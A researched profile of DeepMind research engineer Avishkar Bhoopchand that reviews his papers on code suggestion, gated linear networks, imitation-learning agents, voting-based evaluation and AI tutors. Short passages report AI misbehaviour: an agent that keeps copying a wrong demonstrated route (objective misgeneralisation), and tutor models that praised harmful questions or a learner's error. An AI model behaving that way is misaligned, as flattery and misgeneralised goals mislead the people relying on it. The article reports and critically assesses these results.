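# Avishkar Bhoopchand: career, research and work for the Deep Learning Indaba

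## From Cape Town to DeepMind: education, first papers and posts

Avishkar Bhoopchand is a research engineer from Cape Town who joined the artificial intelligence laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) in 2017 or slightly earlier. Outside work, he helps run the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly gathering that builds machine learning skills and research across Africa ("indaba" is a Zulu word for a meeting). His first paper, in 2016, was about software that suggests code to programmers. His later papers cover how neural networks learn, artificial agents and AI tutors.

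A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit takes in numbers, weights them and passes on a result, and training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs for example data. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of such units. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train an agent, a program that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. The agent receives a reward when things go well, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely.

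A research engineer builds and runs the software and experiments that a laboratory's research depends on. In his undated biography on the Deep Learning Indaba website, Bhoopchand writes that he works mainly on the technical implementation of research projects, which he calls an ideal balance between software engineering and research.

### Education and finance

Bhoopchand took his first degree, in computer science, at the University of Cape Town. In a 2022 interview on DeepMind's website, *Leading a movement to strengthen machine learning in Africa*, he recalls a course on intelligent agents in which the lecturer demonstrated a six-legged robot that had learned to walk from scratch by reinforcement learning. After that, he says, he kept thinking about building systems that learn as people and animals do.

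Machine learning "wasn't really a viable career option in South Africa" at the time, so, like many of his fellow students, he went into finance. He spent six years there as a software engineer and credits the job with teaching him to design large, robust systems. When deep learning began to take off, he worked through online courses, including Andrew Ng's machine learning lectures on Coursera, and won a scholarship to University College London (UCL) for a master's degree in computational statistics and machine learning.

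DeepMind was his "ultimate dream company", but he did not think he had a chance of being hired there. His wife told him he had nothing to lose by applying, so he sent in his CV and eventually received an offer as a research engineer. He says his years in finance were useful preparation because he could rely on his engineering skills day to day while he built up his research skills.

### Suggesting Python code

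Bhoopchand's first paper, *Learning Python Code Suggestion with a Sparse Pointer Network* (Bhoopchand, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2016), dates from November 2016, when he still gave UCL as his affiliation. It addressed a weakness in code editors, which suggest the next piece of code at the cursor. Their suggestions worked well for languages such as Java, where programmers declare each variable's type. Python does not require these declarations, so editors have less information to work with.

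The team started with a language model trained on existing code, which treats a program as a sequence of tokens (names, symbols, keywords) and estimates the probability of each token given all those before it. The baseline was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads a file one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read, in this case a list of 200 numbers that changes with every new token. A function name from the top of the file may leave little trace in those numbers by the time the programmer needs it near the bottom. The test results support this, since the plain LSTM's first suggestion was right for 62.8% of ordinary tokens but only 2.1% of identifiers, the names programmers give their own variables, functions and classes.

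One remedy is attention, which lets the model look back at its own stored outputs for the last 20 or 50 tokens. But the cost of attention rises with the size of the window, and a window of recent tokens fills up with brackets and commas as well as names. The sparse pointer network stores only identifiers, the latest 20 of them, however many other tokens lie between. It works in four steps:

1. When an identifier appears, the model stores a representation of it in context, along with its number in the vocabulary.
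2. At each new position, an attention mechanism compares the current state of the LSTM with the stored representations and gives each a weight. The weights add up to one.
3. The model turns those weights into probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Every word that is not in the memory gets a probability of practically zero.
4. A small controller decides how far to trust the pointer and how far to trust the ordinary language model, and mixes the two.

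If $y$ stands for the language model's probabilities, $i$ for the pointer's, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for the controller's two weights, which add up to one, then the final prediction is

$$y^* = \lambda_1 y + \lambda_2 i.$$

Here is an invented example, with invented numbers:

```python
class Report:
    def __init__(self, folder):
        self.folder = folder
        self.title = "Untitled"

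    # many lines that introduce few new names

    def save(self):
        path = self.
```

Suppose the programmer wants the attribute `folder` next, and the plain language model gives it a probability of 2%. Suppose also that the memory holds three identifiers: the argument `folder`, the attribute `self.folder` and the attribute `self.title`. The model has separate vocabulary entries for the first two, although they look the same to a reader. Attention puts a weight of 0.9 on the attribute `folder` and 0.05 on each of the others. Step 3 exponentiates and rescales these weights, which flattens them and gives the attribute a pointer probability of about 54%. If the controller gives the pointer a weight of 0.7, the final probability is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.54, or about 38%, which makes `folder` a likely first suggestion.

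The team collected code from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They took projects with more than 100 stars (a kind of bookmark), ranked them by how many users had copied them, kept the top 1,000 and dropped those that would not compile under Python 3. That left 949 projects and about 41 million lines, which they released to other researchers. They divided the collection by project, so the test code came from projects not used in training. They also replaced each name defined within a file with an anonymous label, such as "attribute" plus a random number. This helps a model generalise across projects but removes the information in well-chosen names.

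The main test results reported by Bhoopchand and colleagues are below. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity | First suggestion right | First suggestion right, identifiers only | Right answer in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 14.01 | 57.91% | 2.1% | 76.30% |
| LSTM, attention over 20 tokens | 11.74 | 61.30% | 21.4% | 79.32% |
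| LSTM, attention over 50 tokens | 10.05 | 63.21% | 30.2% | 81.69% |
| Sparse pointer network, 20 identifiers | 9.18 | 62.97% | 27.3% | 82.62% |

The paper's main claim is a gain of five percentage points over the LSTM, with identifiers predicted 13 times more accurately. Both figures are correct, but ordinary attention accounts for much of the gain. With a 50-token window, attention did slightly better than the sparse pointer network on first suggestions, though the gap is only a quarter of a point and the table has no repeated training runs, so it is too small to draw conclusions from. The pointer network did better on perplexity and on the top five suggestions, with a memory of 20 items instead of 50. It can also refer to identifiers further back in the code. In one of the team's examples, the right answer was a class attribute declared 67 tokens earlier, outside the 50-token window, and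 only the pointer network made a good suggestion.

Bhoopchand is the first of four authors. The others, Tim Rocktäschel, Earl Barr and Sebastian Riedel, were also in UCL's computer science department. The dates suggest that the paper may have grown out of his master's project, but the four authors do not mention a dissertation in their acknowledgements, and Bhoopchand does not make the connection in his interview or his biography. His university e-mail address ends in ".15", which suggests that he enrolled in 2015, and the reference list includes web pages consulted in July and August 2016, when a one-year master's student would typically be writing a dissertation.

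The authors submitted the paper to ICLR 2017, a leading machine learning conference. Bhoopchand's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists it only as a preprint. *Code Completion with Neural Attention and Pointer Networks*, a 2018 conference paper by other researchers on the same problem, cites it. Code suggestion has since moved from predicting the next token in a single file to large language models that write, test and rewrite whole programs.

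### Networks that learn without backpropagation

Bhoopchand's first published work at DeepMind was on the more basic question of how a neural network should learn. The usual method is backpropagation, in which the training program measures the error in the network's prediction and passes error signals back through the layers to work out how each weight should change. Networks trained this way usually need many passes over their data and tend to lose old skills while learning new ones.

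In *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks*, Veness, Lattimore and colleagues (2017) described an alternative that draws on data compression, where programs predict the next bit of a file as they read it. They proved that a large enough network of this kind, with suitable gates, can learn any continuous density function as closely as desired. Their proof also covers the procedure that finds the weights, whereas most such theorems about neural networks establish only that good weights exist. Veness, Lattimore and colleagues (2019) then developed the idea into a general machine learning method in *Gated Linear Networks*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021.

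In a gated linear network every unit tries to predict the final answer itself. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image shows the digit 7. Each unit receives the probabilities that the previous layer produced and combines them into its own:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot \mathrm{logit}(p_{\text{previous}})).$$

The logit function maps probabilities onto the whole number line, $w$ holds the unit's weights, and $\sigma$ maps the weighted sum back to between 0 and 1. Suppose two earlier units output 0.8 and 0.6, and the weights are 0.5 each. The new unit then outputs about 0.71. If the image is a 7, this is 0.29 too low, and the unit raises both weights in proportion to that error, with the larger increase for the more confident input. This update uses no information from later layers. Each unit's learning problem is also convex, so the search for good weights can't get stuck at a solution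 that is only locally best.

Without gates, a stack of such units would be too simple, because it would collapse into a single linear formula. Each unit therefore has several sets of weights, and its gate selects one based on the input. In the main version, random flat boundaries divide the space of possible inputs, and the choice of weights depends on which side of each boundary the input lies. Four boundaries give 16 sets of weights.

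The team tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and reached 98% accuracy after a single pass through the training data. They also trained networks on a series of eight tasks, each with the digits' pixels scrambled differently, and measured how well the networks retained the earlier tasks. With one pass per task, the gated linear network retained more than a conventional network using elastic weight consolidation, a technique designed to prevent forgetting. With ten passes per task, elastic weight consolidation did better. Veness and colleagues attribute the gated linear network's retention to its gates, which mostly switch on different weights for different tasks because the inputs look so different. Scrambled pixels suit this mechanism well, and tasks with similar inputs would be a harder test. The team also acknowledges that the network gives up learning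 its own intermediate features, a large part of what makes deep learning work, because every unit predicts the answer directly.

Bhoopchand contributed substantially to this work. In 2017 he, Joel Veness and Tor Lattimore were joint first authors. In 2019 the same three and David Budden, out of eleven authors, were credited with equal contributions. Neither author list shows who did the theory and who wrote the software.

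### Posts at DeepMind

Bhoopchand does not give the year he joined DeepMind in either the interview or the biography. The papers narrow it down. He was using a UCL address in November 2016 and a Google one in December 2017, so he most likely joined between those two dates. After that, the dated evidence of his position runs as follows:

- **December 2017:** an author of the first gated linear networks paper, with the affiliation "Google, DeepMind" and no job title.
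- **2022, before August:** research engineer and technical lead, in the Game Theory and Multi-agent team, according to DeepMind. The project he had recently worked on there was about agents that learn by watching others.
- **November 2022:** "senior research engineer at DeepMind", in INFORMS's *Deep Learning Indaba* (2022), an article in the student magazine of an American operations research society.
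- **July 2024:** "research engineer at DeepMind", in the notes to iAfrikan's *Leadership And Collaboration In AI* (2024), a podcast interview recorded at the 2023 Indaba in Ghana.
- **August 2026:** a presenter of a tutorial on training language models, on a page where Google Research sets out what Google's researchers were doing at that year's Indaba in Lagos.

The word "senior" appears only in the INFORMS article. The podcast notes probably omit it through loose wording, since nothing else suggests that his grade changed. The 2026 page is good evidence that he was still at Google that summer, but it covers staff of both Google Research and Google DeepMind and does not give his title or team. His current title and team are therefore uncertain, and his last recorded team is the one from 2022.

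## Agents that learn by watching others and adapt to new tasks

When DeepMind asked Bhoopchand in 2022 which projects he was proudest of, he chose his first in large-scale reinforcement learning. He and his colleagues had trained an agent to watch an expert perform an unfamiliar task, copy it immediately and continue after the expert left. They called this cultural transmission, the term for how people and some animals learn behaviour from one another. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) described the agent in a preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. A revised version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), appeared in *Nature Communications*.

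Most imitation learning happens during training. Engineers collect demonstrations of a task and adjust a network until it reproduces them, and a new task requires new demonstrations and more training. The DeepMind team wanted a network that could learn from a demonstrator after training had ended, using only its memory. Kamal Ndousse and colleagues had partly achieved this in 2020 with agents that followed an expert around a flat grid, but those agents could not repeat the route once the expert was gone.

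### The task and the expert

The team built a simulated landscape called GoalCycle3D. Each world is a square between 16 and 37 metres across, with bumpy ground, obstacles to walk round and barriers to jump over or duck under. It contains several coloured spheres, and a player scores by repeatedly entering them in the right order. The first sphere always earns a point. After that, the player gains a point for each correct sphere and loses one for each wrong sphere.

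The order changes with every episode, and nothing in the landscape reveals it. The reverse of the right order also counts as correct, so with $n$ spheres a random guess succeeds with probability $2/(n-1)!$. That probability is one in three for four spheres, one in 12 for five and one in 60 for six.

The expert is a scripted bot that is programmed from the start with the right order for visiting the spheres. The agent earns points only from the spheres, not for copying the bot, so an agent that learns to follow the bot does so because following earns it more points. The agent senses its surroundings through a 14-by-14 grid of rays, much like a laser scanner, which detect what they hit and how far away it is.

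### The training ingredients

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because an agent training alone lost points for wrong guesses and learned to avoid the spheres altogether. The team added five components, abbreviated to MEDAL-ADR, and then removed them in turn to see what each contributed. The first four results below come from almost empty worlds and the last from worlds with obstacles.

| Ingredient | What it does | Result without it |
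|---|---|---|
| Memory | An LSTM carries information from one step to the next | The agent scores zero |
| Expert | The bot visits the spheres in the right order | The agent scores zero and avoids the spheres |
| Expert dropout | The bot disappears and reappears at random within an episode | The agent follows well but cannot repeat the route alone |
| Attention loss | The network also has to estimate where the other player is | The agent scores zero and treats the bot as background |
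| Automatic domain randomisation | Training worlds become harder as the agent improves | A random mix of difficulties gives about half as much transmission, and starting with the hardest worlds gives almost none |

The attention loss is a second training objective that penalises errors in the network's estimate of the other player's position. The agent never receives the true position as an input, so it doesn't need it after training. The team found a single unit in the trained agent's memory whose activity showed whether the expert was present.

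Automatic domain randomisation controls seven settings, including the size of the world, the density of obstacles and the speed of the bot. It tests the agent at the edge of each setting's range, then widens the range if the agent performs well and narrows it if the agent performs badly. The main training run took more than 300 hours.

Harder worlds also keep the bot useful. In a small, empty world of fixed difficulty, the agent went through four phases of training. It first moved around aimlessly, then learned to follow the bot, then learned to remember the route, and finally stopped needing the bot because it could test different orders itself. Raising the difficulty kept the agent in the third phase, as the 2022 team wanted.

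### One episode

Bhoopchand and colleagues illustrate the result with an episode in which a human plays the expert. The agent, a blue avatar, starts in a world it was not trained in and has no information about the right order. Its rays detect the human's red avatar, and the agent moves towards it.

The human then moves through the spheres, and the agent follows over the rough ground and around the obstacles. The agent enters the spheres too, so it also collects points. At every step, its LSTM receives what the rays detect and the reward from the previous step, so the running summary comes to include both the route and the fact that it earns reward.

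Halfway through such a test, the expert disappears and the agent repeats the route alone. Its weights have not changed since training ended, so whatever it has learned about this route is held in its memory and is lost when the episode ends.

### Measuring transmission

A high score alone would not prove that the agent had learned from the expert, because it might have found the order by itself. The team therefore ran the same agent under three conditions: with the expert present throughout ($A_{\text{full}}$), with no expert ($A_{\text{solo}}$), and with the expert present for only the first half ($A_{\text{half}}$). With $E$ as the expert's own score, the measure of cultural transmission is

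$$\mathrm{CT} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}.$$

Suppose the expert scores 20. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores 20 with the expert, 0 alone and 10 when the expert leaves halfway, which gives a metric value of 0.75. If the agent also remembers the route, it scores 20 even when the expert leaves halfway, and the value is 1. An agent that ignores the expert gets a value of about 0, however well it plays.

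The team acknowledges a drawback of the scale. Following alone already scores 0.75, and combining imperfect following with imperfect memory can give the same score. The separate recall tests are therefore better evidence than the main score.

### Tests with the expert gone

For the tests with human demonstrators, a team member who knew the right order played each task, and the software replayed the recorded route. In the training run that the preprint covers in most detail, transmission with these human routes reached 0.85 in empty worlds with four spheres and was lower with five. The agent had trained only with bots, which move quite differently from people.

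To test recall, the team showed the agent a route for 900 steps and then removed the expert for up to nine more periods of 900 steps. The agent kept scoring well for several of them, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps each. An agent trained without expert dropout failed as soon as the expert left.

Another test came from animal research, where scientists have used it since a 1965 study of budgerigars. The animal sees only one of two equally good solutions to a problem, and a strong preference for that solution is evidence of copying. For the agent, the two solutions were the two directions round the spheres. In 1,000 trials, every circuit it completed went in the direction it had seen.

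The agent also handled many worlds outside the range of its training. It remembered routes through four and five spheres, and the simplest routes through six. On more complex six-sphere routes, it could follow the expert bot but not remember the route. The same was true when rough terrain and dense obstacles were both well beyond the training range. The agent could still recall the route with up to 30% random noise in the bot's movements.

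When the expert bot demonstrated a wrong order, the agent copied it and kept repeating the wrong route after the bot had gone. The team calls this objective misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent learned a goal that matched the intended one only under training conditions. Nearly every expert in training had been right, so copying the expert worked as well as finding the rewarded order. The team suggests training with a mixture of good and bad experts, so that an agent learns whom to copy.

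The journal version, by Bhoopchand and colleagues, sets out further limits. All the human demonstrations came from one person on the team, so they don't show how the agent would do with people in general. The tests also don't show whether the agent remembered a path through space or the order of the spheres. Moving the spheres when the expert disappeared would have distinguished the two, and it seems a fairly easy experiment to run. The task is forgiving, since episodes are short, the right order stays the same throughout and no mistake is irreversible. The method also needs a competent expert to train with, which is easy to script for this game but not for most real tasks.

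### From copying to cultural evolution

In his DeepMind interview, Bhoopchand said that now the team had shown cultural transmission in artificial agents, it might be possible to use cultural evolution to help generate artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad, human-like abilities. The idea comes from a theory that people became capable over history largely by inheriting skills, improving them a little and passing them on.

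The experiment covers only a small part of cultural evolution, for which the preprint lists three requirements: variation, selection and inheritance. The agent provides inheritance, but only in a single step, from a bot or a human to one agent. In the tests, no agent taught another, and no skill built up over generations. Selection is the weakest point, because an agent that copies wrong routes as faithfully as right ones would pass on errors along with improvements.

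The best evidence for Bhoopchand's position is the fourth phase of training, in which the agent learned to find the order by itself and outscored the bot. Agents trained without an expert never reached that phase, so imitation did lead the agent to surpass the bot it had imitated. The journal version gives much more weight to this result, which the preprint largely set aside. But part of the gain arose because the bot always passed through the centre of each sphere, when touching the edge was enough to score. The improvement also came from further training of the same network, and nobody tested whether the agent could pass it on.

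The claims became more cautious between the two versions. The 2022 version said the work paved the way for cultural evolution "as an algorithm" for developing AGI. The 2023 version gave cultural evolution "an algorithmic role", described cultural transmission as necessary for it but perhaps not sufficient, and left training over successive generations to future work. Bhoopchand's "may be possible" is fair as a hypothesis, but these results give little reason to think it likely.

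### Adapting by trial and error

In his next large project, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent) to work out unfamiliar tasks within minutes by trial and error, without needing an expert.

The tasks take place in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world whose rules vary. Under one rule, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a purple cube and a new black cube replace them. Some rules are hidden from the player. In the test task "Wrong Pair Disappears", the player has to hold a black cube, but the world starts with none. One pair of objects produces the cube, another pair destroys the objects needed to make it, and the player has to find out which is which. The system can generate at least $10^{40}$ different tasks, from which the team drew a training pool of 25 billion.

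AdA gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world resets after each attempt but the agent's memory does not, so a failed attempt can still be useful if it rules something out. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning. Training slowly adjusts the network's weights over billions of steps, after which the network can learn quickly with its weights fixed. The cultural transmission agent worked on the same principle, but AdA uses a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, as its memory instead, which lets it look back over earlier attempts. A plain recurrent network of the same size did much worse.

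The choice of training tasks mattered too. Most tasks drawn at random are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so the team compared two ways of picking those at the edge of its ability:

- **Filtering.** The program runs each candidate task ten times with AdA and ten times with a player that does nothing. It rejects the task if doing nothing already scores well, if AdA has already mastered it, or if AdA's scores hardly vary.
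- **Replay.** The program keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks on which AdA's predictions of its own reward are furthest off, and trains on those. It counts only the errors in the last attempt, because errors in early attempts are a normal part of exploring.

Both methods clearly beat random selection, and replay did best when the agent had many attempts. The tasks that each method selected became more complex during training, although nobody had programmed this.

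AdA's score improved with extra attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 test tasks outside the training set. In the task "Wrong Pair Disappears", it spent its first attempts trying different combinations. After finding the right pair, it fetched the objects more directly. With eight attempts, it came close to the score of a version trained specially on the test tasks.

### The comparison with human players

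Bauer and colleagues recruited 100 people to play 30 tasks that the team had designed by hand. The players first practised on 23 other tasks. Each then played all 30 tasks, with one, two, three, five or eight attempts at each, giving about 19 results for every combination of task and number of attempts. People and AdA both improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as people did.

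This supports the paper's claim about the speed of adaptation but is much weaker evidence about overall skill. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, and the team measured every score against a version of AdA trained specially on the tasks. The team therefore also plotted each group's results relative to its own best score, which makes the rates of improvement easier to compare but removes any difference between the groups' best scores.

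Preparation was also very unequal. The main single-player version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which would be more than a century of play even if each step were a single frame at 30 frames a second. "Human timescale" describes how quickly AdA picks up a new task after that training.

Human players could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not, because such situations were extremely rare in XLand, its training environment. AdA solved some tasks that the players could not, probably because those tasks needed precise control.

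AdA could also make some use of a demonstration, although its training included none. When a specially trained teacher controlled AdA's avatar during the first attempt, AdA scored better on later attempts than it did without help, though not as well as the teacher. This form of imitation is easier than the one in the 2022 project because AdA saw the demonstration from its own point of view and did not have to translate another avatar's movements into its own.

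### Bhoopchand's part in the two projects

Both papers list their authors alphabetically, so Bhoopchand's place as first of 18 on the cultural transmission paper doesn't indicate how much he contributed. The 2022 contributions statement credits him with research, infrastructure, technical management, developing the learning process and editing the manuscript. It credits the underlying concept to Edward Hughes and Richard Everett, the corresponding authors. Everett, Evan Senter and Lei Zhang shared the technical management with him.

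His role in the second project was at least as senior. Bauer and colleagues list him as one of 13 core contributors among 27 authors, and credit only him and Jakob Bauer with "technical leadership". He also worked on evaluation, infrastructure, task design and writing, while other colleagues ran the human experiments. Feryal Behbahani and Hughes led the team and set its research direction. Zhang, Adrian Collister and Alexander Zacherl worked on both projects, and Tim Rocktäschel, a co-author of Bhoopchand's first paper, gave strategic advice on the second. According to the project's website, the team gave a talk on the work at ICML 2023, a leading machine learning conference.

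Bhoopchand told DeepMind that he had to learn a lot on the research side for the cultural transmission project, because it combined machine learning with social science, and that progress was slow at times. He said he was most proud of how inclusive the team had been.

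## Judging AI systems: voting methods and AI tutors

Bhoopchand had worked on agents that faced thousands of different tasks, where no single score shows which version is best. His next two papers are about how to evaluate AI systems. In the first, he and his co-authors rank systems when different tests put them in different orders. In the second, a much larger team tries to measure good teaching, which is hard to define.

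### Tasks as voters

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) evaluates AI agents with a method taken from the study of elections. Social choice theory studies rules for combining many individual rankings into one collective ranking. The method treats each task as a voter and the agents as candidates. Each task's "ballot" ranks the agents from best to worst by their results on that task.

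The usual alternative is to average the scores, which can mislead when tasks use different units. Here is an invented example:

| Agent | Quiz (% right) | Coding (% solved) | Arcade game (points) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 300 | 156.7 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 400 | 183.3 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 900 | 330.0 |

The average puts C first and A last. But A beats each of the others on two of the three tasks, and B beats C on two, so majority voting gives the opposite order, with A first and C last. The arcade game dominates the average only because its scores are in the hundreds. If its designers had awarded a tenth as many points, the rankings on each task would stay the same, but the averages would be 66.7, 63.3 and 60, and A would come first.

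Researchers often rescale scores before averaging them, for instance so that 100 equals human performance. This helps, but the average then depends on which humans are used as the baseline.

### Choosing a voting rule

Lanctot and colleagues compare nine ways to count ballots. One property they look for is that a Condorcet winner, an agent that beats every other agent on a majority of tasks, should come first. Another is that adding near-copies of an agent should not change the ranking. This matters in AI because developers often test many slightly different versions of one system.

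The Borda count, a common voting rule, fails the copying test. It gives an agent one point for every agent ranked below it on each task. In the example above, A gets 4 points, B gets 3 and C gets 2. Adding three copies of C that do slightly worse than C on every task changes the totals to 10 for A, 9 for B and 11 for C. C moves from last to first without improving, because the copies rank below it in the arcade game and earn it extra points there.

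Eight of the rules compare as follows on these two properties:

| Rule | How it works | Condorcet winner always first | Unaffected by near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Counts first places | No | No |
| Borda | Adds points for each agent ranked below | No | No |
| Single transferable vote | Repeatedly drops the agent with the fewest first places | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Counts head-to-head wins | Yes | No |
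| Kemeny-Young | Finds the ranking that contradicts the ballots least | Yes | No |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts the clearest head-to-head results first | Yes | Yes |
| Schulze | Compares chains of head-to-head wins | Yes | Yes |
| Maximal lotteries | Gives each agent a probability of being chosen | Yes | Yes |

The ninth, approval voting, counts the tasks on which an agent is good enough, so the result depends on the threshold the evaluator sets.

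Lanctot and colleagues single out maximal lotteries. Let $M_{xy}$ be the number of tasks on which agent $x$ beats agent $y$, minus the number on which $y$ beats $x$. The rule looks for probabilities $p_x$, adding up to one, such that

$$\sum_x p_x M_{xy} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } y.$$

An agent drawn at random with these probabilities will, on average, win at least as many tasks as it loses against any rival. In the first example, A gets a probability of one.

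The rule is most useful when there is no clear winner. Suppose the three tasks rank the agents A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A beats B on two tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, as in rock-paper-scissors. The lottery gives each agent a probability of one third, which shows the evaluator that the three form a cycle. Adding copies of C could split C's third but could not reduce the probabilities of A and B. A computer can find the probabilities quickly, even with many agents. To get a full ranking, the evaluator removes the agents that received a nonzero probability and runs the rule again on the rest.

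### Games, language models and human players

The team tested voting as a way to rank agents that play Atari video games, language models from the AgentBench and HELM test collections, and people who play Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy board game. The team treated each Diplomacy game as a voter that ranks its players. An appendix covers 150 agents and 46 tasks from the AdA project.

Lanctot and colleagues compared voting with two established methods. Elo, the rating system used in chess, gives each player a single number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. Nash averaging treats evaluation as a game between one player who picks agents and another who picks tasks, and uses the solution to weight both. They found that voting could be more robust than either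 method, revealed patterns that were not visible in the raw scores, and could predict Diplomacy results better than Elo.

HELM shows why the choice of voting rule matters. Its original leaderboard ranked language models by mean win rate, the share of other models that each one beat, averaged over the tests. This is a rescaled Borda count, so a developer could have changed the ranking by entering several similar models.

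The main objection to voting is that rankings ignore how far apart the scores are. Suppose one agent scores 91, 91 and 5 on three exams and another scores 90 on all of them. The first wins the vote by two exams to one, although most people would rather use the second. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their method ignores the size of scores. But voting needs only rankings or pairwise comparisons, so it works where scores have no common scale, or where people have only said which of two answers they prefer. This is a good reason to use voting for a mixture of quizzes and arcade games, but a much weaker one for exams marked in the same way, where one disastrous result may matter more than two narrow wins.

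The voting rule's protection against copied agents also doesn't extend to copied tasks. Ten similar coding tests would outvote three tests of other skills unless the evaluator gave the coding tests less weight, and the rule cannot determine those weights.

Rofin and colleagues published a similar method, Vote'N'Rank, in the same year, as Lanctot and his co-authors note in a follow-up, *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024). Its method gives each agent a numerical rating and adjusts the ratings until they contradict as few of the recorded comparisons as possible. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025) tested it on 31,049 Diplomacy games between 52,958 people. Each person played about four games on average, so fewer than one pair in a thousand could have met in these games. The new method came closest to the best possible ranking on games held back for testing.

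Bhoopchand is sixth of nine authors on the 2023 paper and is not among the ten on the follow-up. The appendix on AdA is closest to his own work, since he had been one of that project's two technical leads. He may have worked on it, but that is a guess. The first author, Marc Lanctot, worked at Google DeepMind, and Kate Larson worked there and at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The team last revised the paper in June 2025.

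### Turning good teaching into benchmarks

AI tutors have no obvious score to rank them by. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues set out to adapt Gemini 1.0, then Google's main language model, to one-to-one tutoring. Developers train such models to be helpful, which often means giving a student the answer. Education researchers haven't agreed on a list of best practices to train for instead, and each group building AI tutors tended to use its own measures.

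The team ran workshops in the UK with 60 learners and 34 educators, and combined what they heard with research on learning. They settled on five principles: encourage active learning, avoid overloading the learner, help learners think about their own thinking, stimulate curiosity, and adapt to the learner's goals and needs. Working with teachers, they then turned each principle into behaviour that a judge could check. Active learning, for example, became several different tests:

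- **Whole conversations.** Teachers rated statements such as "The tutor makes the student think by asking questions where appropriate".
- **Single replies.** Teachers decided whether a particular teaching move was called for at that point and, if so, whether the tutor made it.
- **Automatic tests.** A second language model, the critic, checked one narrow behaviour, such as not revealing the answer.

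The team built seven benchmarks in this way and used them to compare two tutors. One was LearnLM-Tutor, a version of Gemini 1.0 with further training on tutoring conversations. Teachers wrote some of these conversations with AI help, and language models playing both tutor and student produced others. The other tutor was Gemini 1.0 with detailed written instructions on how to teach. The main results from Jurenka and colleagues were:

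| Judge | What they judged | Result for LearnLM-Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | Their own 45-minute session | Higher on most of seven questions, but only one difference was statistically significant |
| Teachers | Single replies | Significantly better at engaging the learner |
| Teachers | Whole conversations | Higher on all but one item, with two significant differences, both on active learning |
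| Teachers | Pairs of conversations | Preferred on four questions out of five, with no preference on accuracy |
| AI critics | Replies to test prompts | Higher on engagement, spotting misconceptions, guiding learners and staying on topic |

In one automatic test, a learner says that dissolving salt produces negatively charged sodium and positively charged chlorine, which is the wrong way round. LearnLM-Tutor corrected the mistake and scored 1, while the instructed Gemini praised the learner's understanding and scored 0.

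These results support the claim that extra training made the tutor more engaging than instructions alone did, but they are weaker evidence that it taught better overall. The same principles shaped the training conversations and the tests, and the team used the critics' scores to guide development from one version to the next. Teachers' ratings rose along with the critics' scores, which is some evidence that the tutor wasn't just learning to get higher scores from the critics.

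The principles also conflicted with one another. Earlier versions frustrated users by asking too many questions, so the team made the tutor more willing to give answers, and its score for guiding learners to the answer fell. Training it to encourage questions also led one early version to praise 73% of harmful test questions while declining them or asking for clarification. The team trained it to stop doing this, and the rate fell to 2% in the final version.

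None of the seven benchmarks measured whether anyone learned more. The team also offered the tutor to students on an introductory programming course at Arizona State University. There, 74 people used it, and the team interviewed ten of them. Nine preferred it to other kinds of help, mainly because it answered instantly. Five felt they had to check its answers or could not trust them, and three were not confident that they could keep learning to code without it.

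Bhoopchand is tenth of more than 70 authors. He is not among the technical, research and workstream leads marked in the author list, so his contribution is unclear. Irina Jurenka and Markus Kunesch are joint first authors. Other co-authors include Shakir Mohamed and Zoubin Ghahramani, both at Google DeepMind.

### From ratings to a classroom trial

In the May 2024 paper, Google's team argued that most good teaching is too subtle to put into written instructions. By December, in *LearnLM*, the LearnLM Team (2024) had instead concluded that ideal tutoring varies too much between subjects, ages and cultures for one definition, and that teachers and developers should specify what they want. The team therefore trained its model to follow teaching instructions more faithfully. Experts preferred this model to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the version of Gemini it was built on, all of which developers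 have long since replaced.

*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Sierra Leone that measured learning itself. It followed 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. For eight weeks in late 2025, half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly lessons, with students working in pairs on lessons their teachers had prepared. The other half had ordinary lessons. An outside organisation set and scored the tests without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

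Students in the Gemini classes gained an extra 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The team equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. The Gemini classes also used tablets or computers, pair work and specially planned lessons. Teachers of both groups received the same training, so training doesn't explain the gain. But no group had the devices and lesson plans without AI, so the trial can't separate Gemini's effect from theirs.

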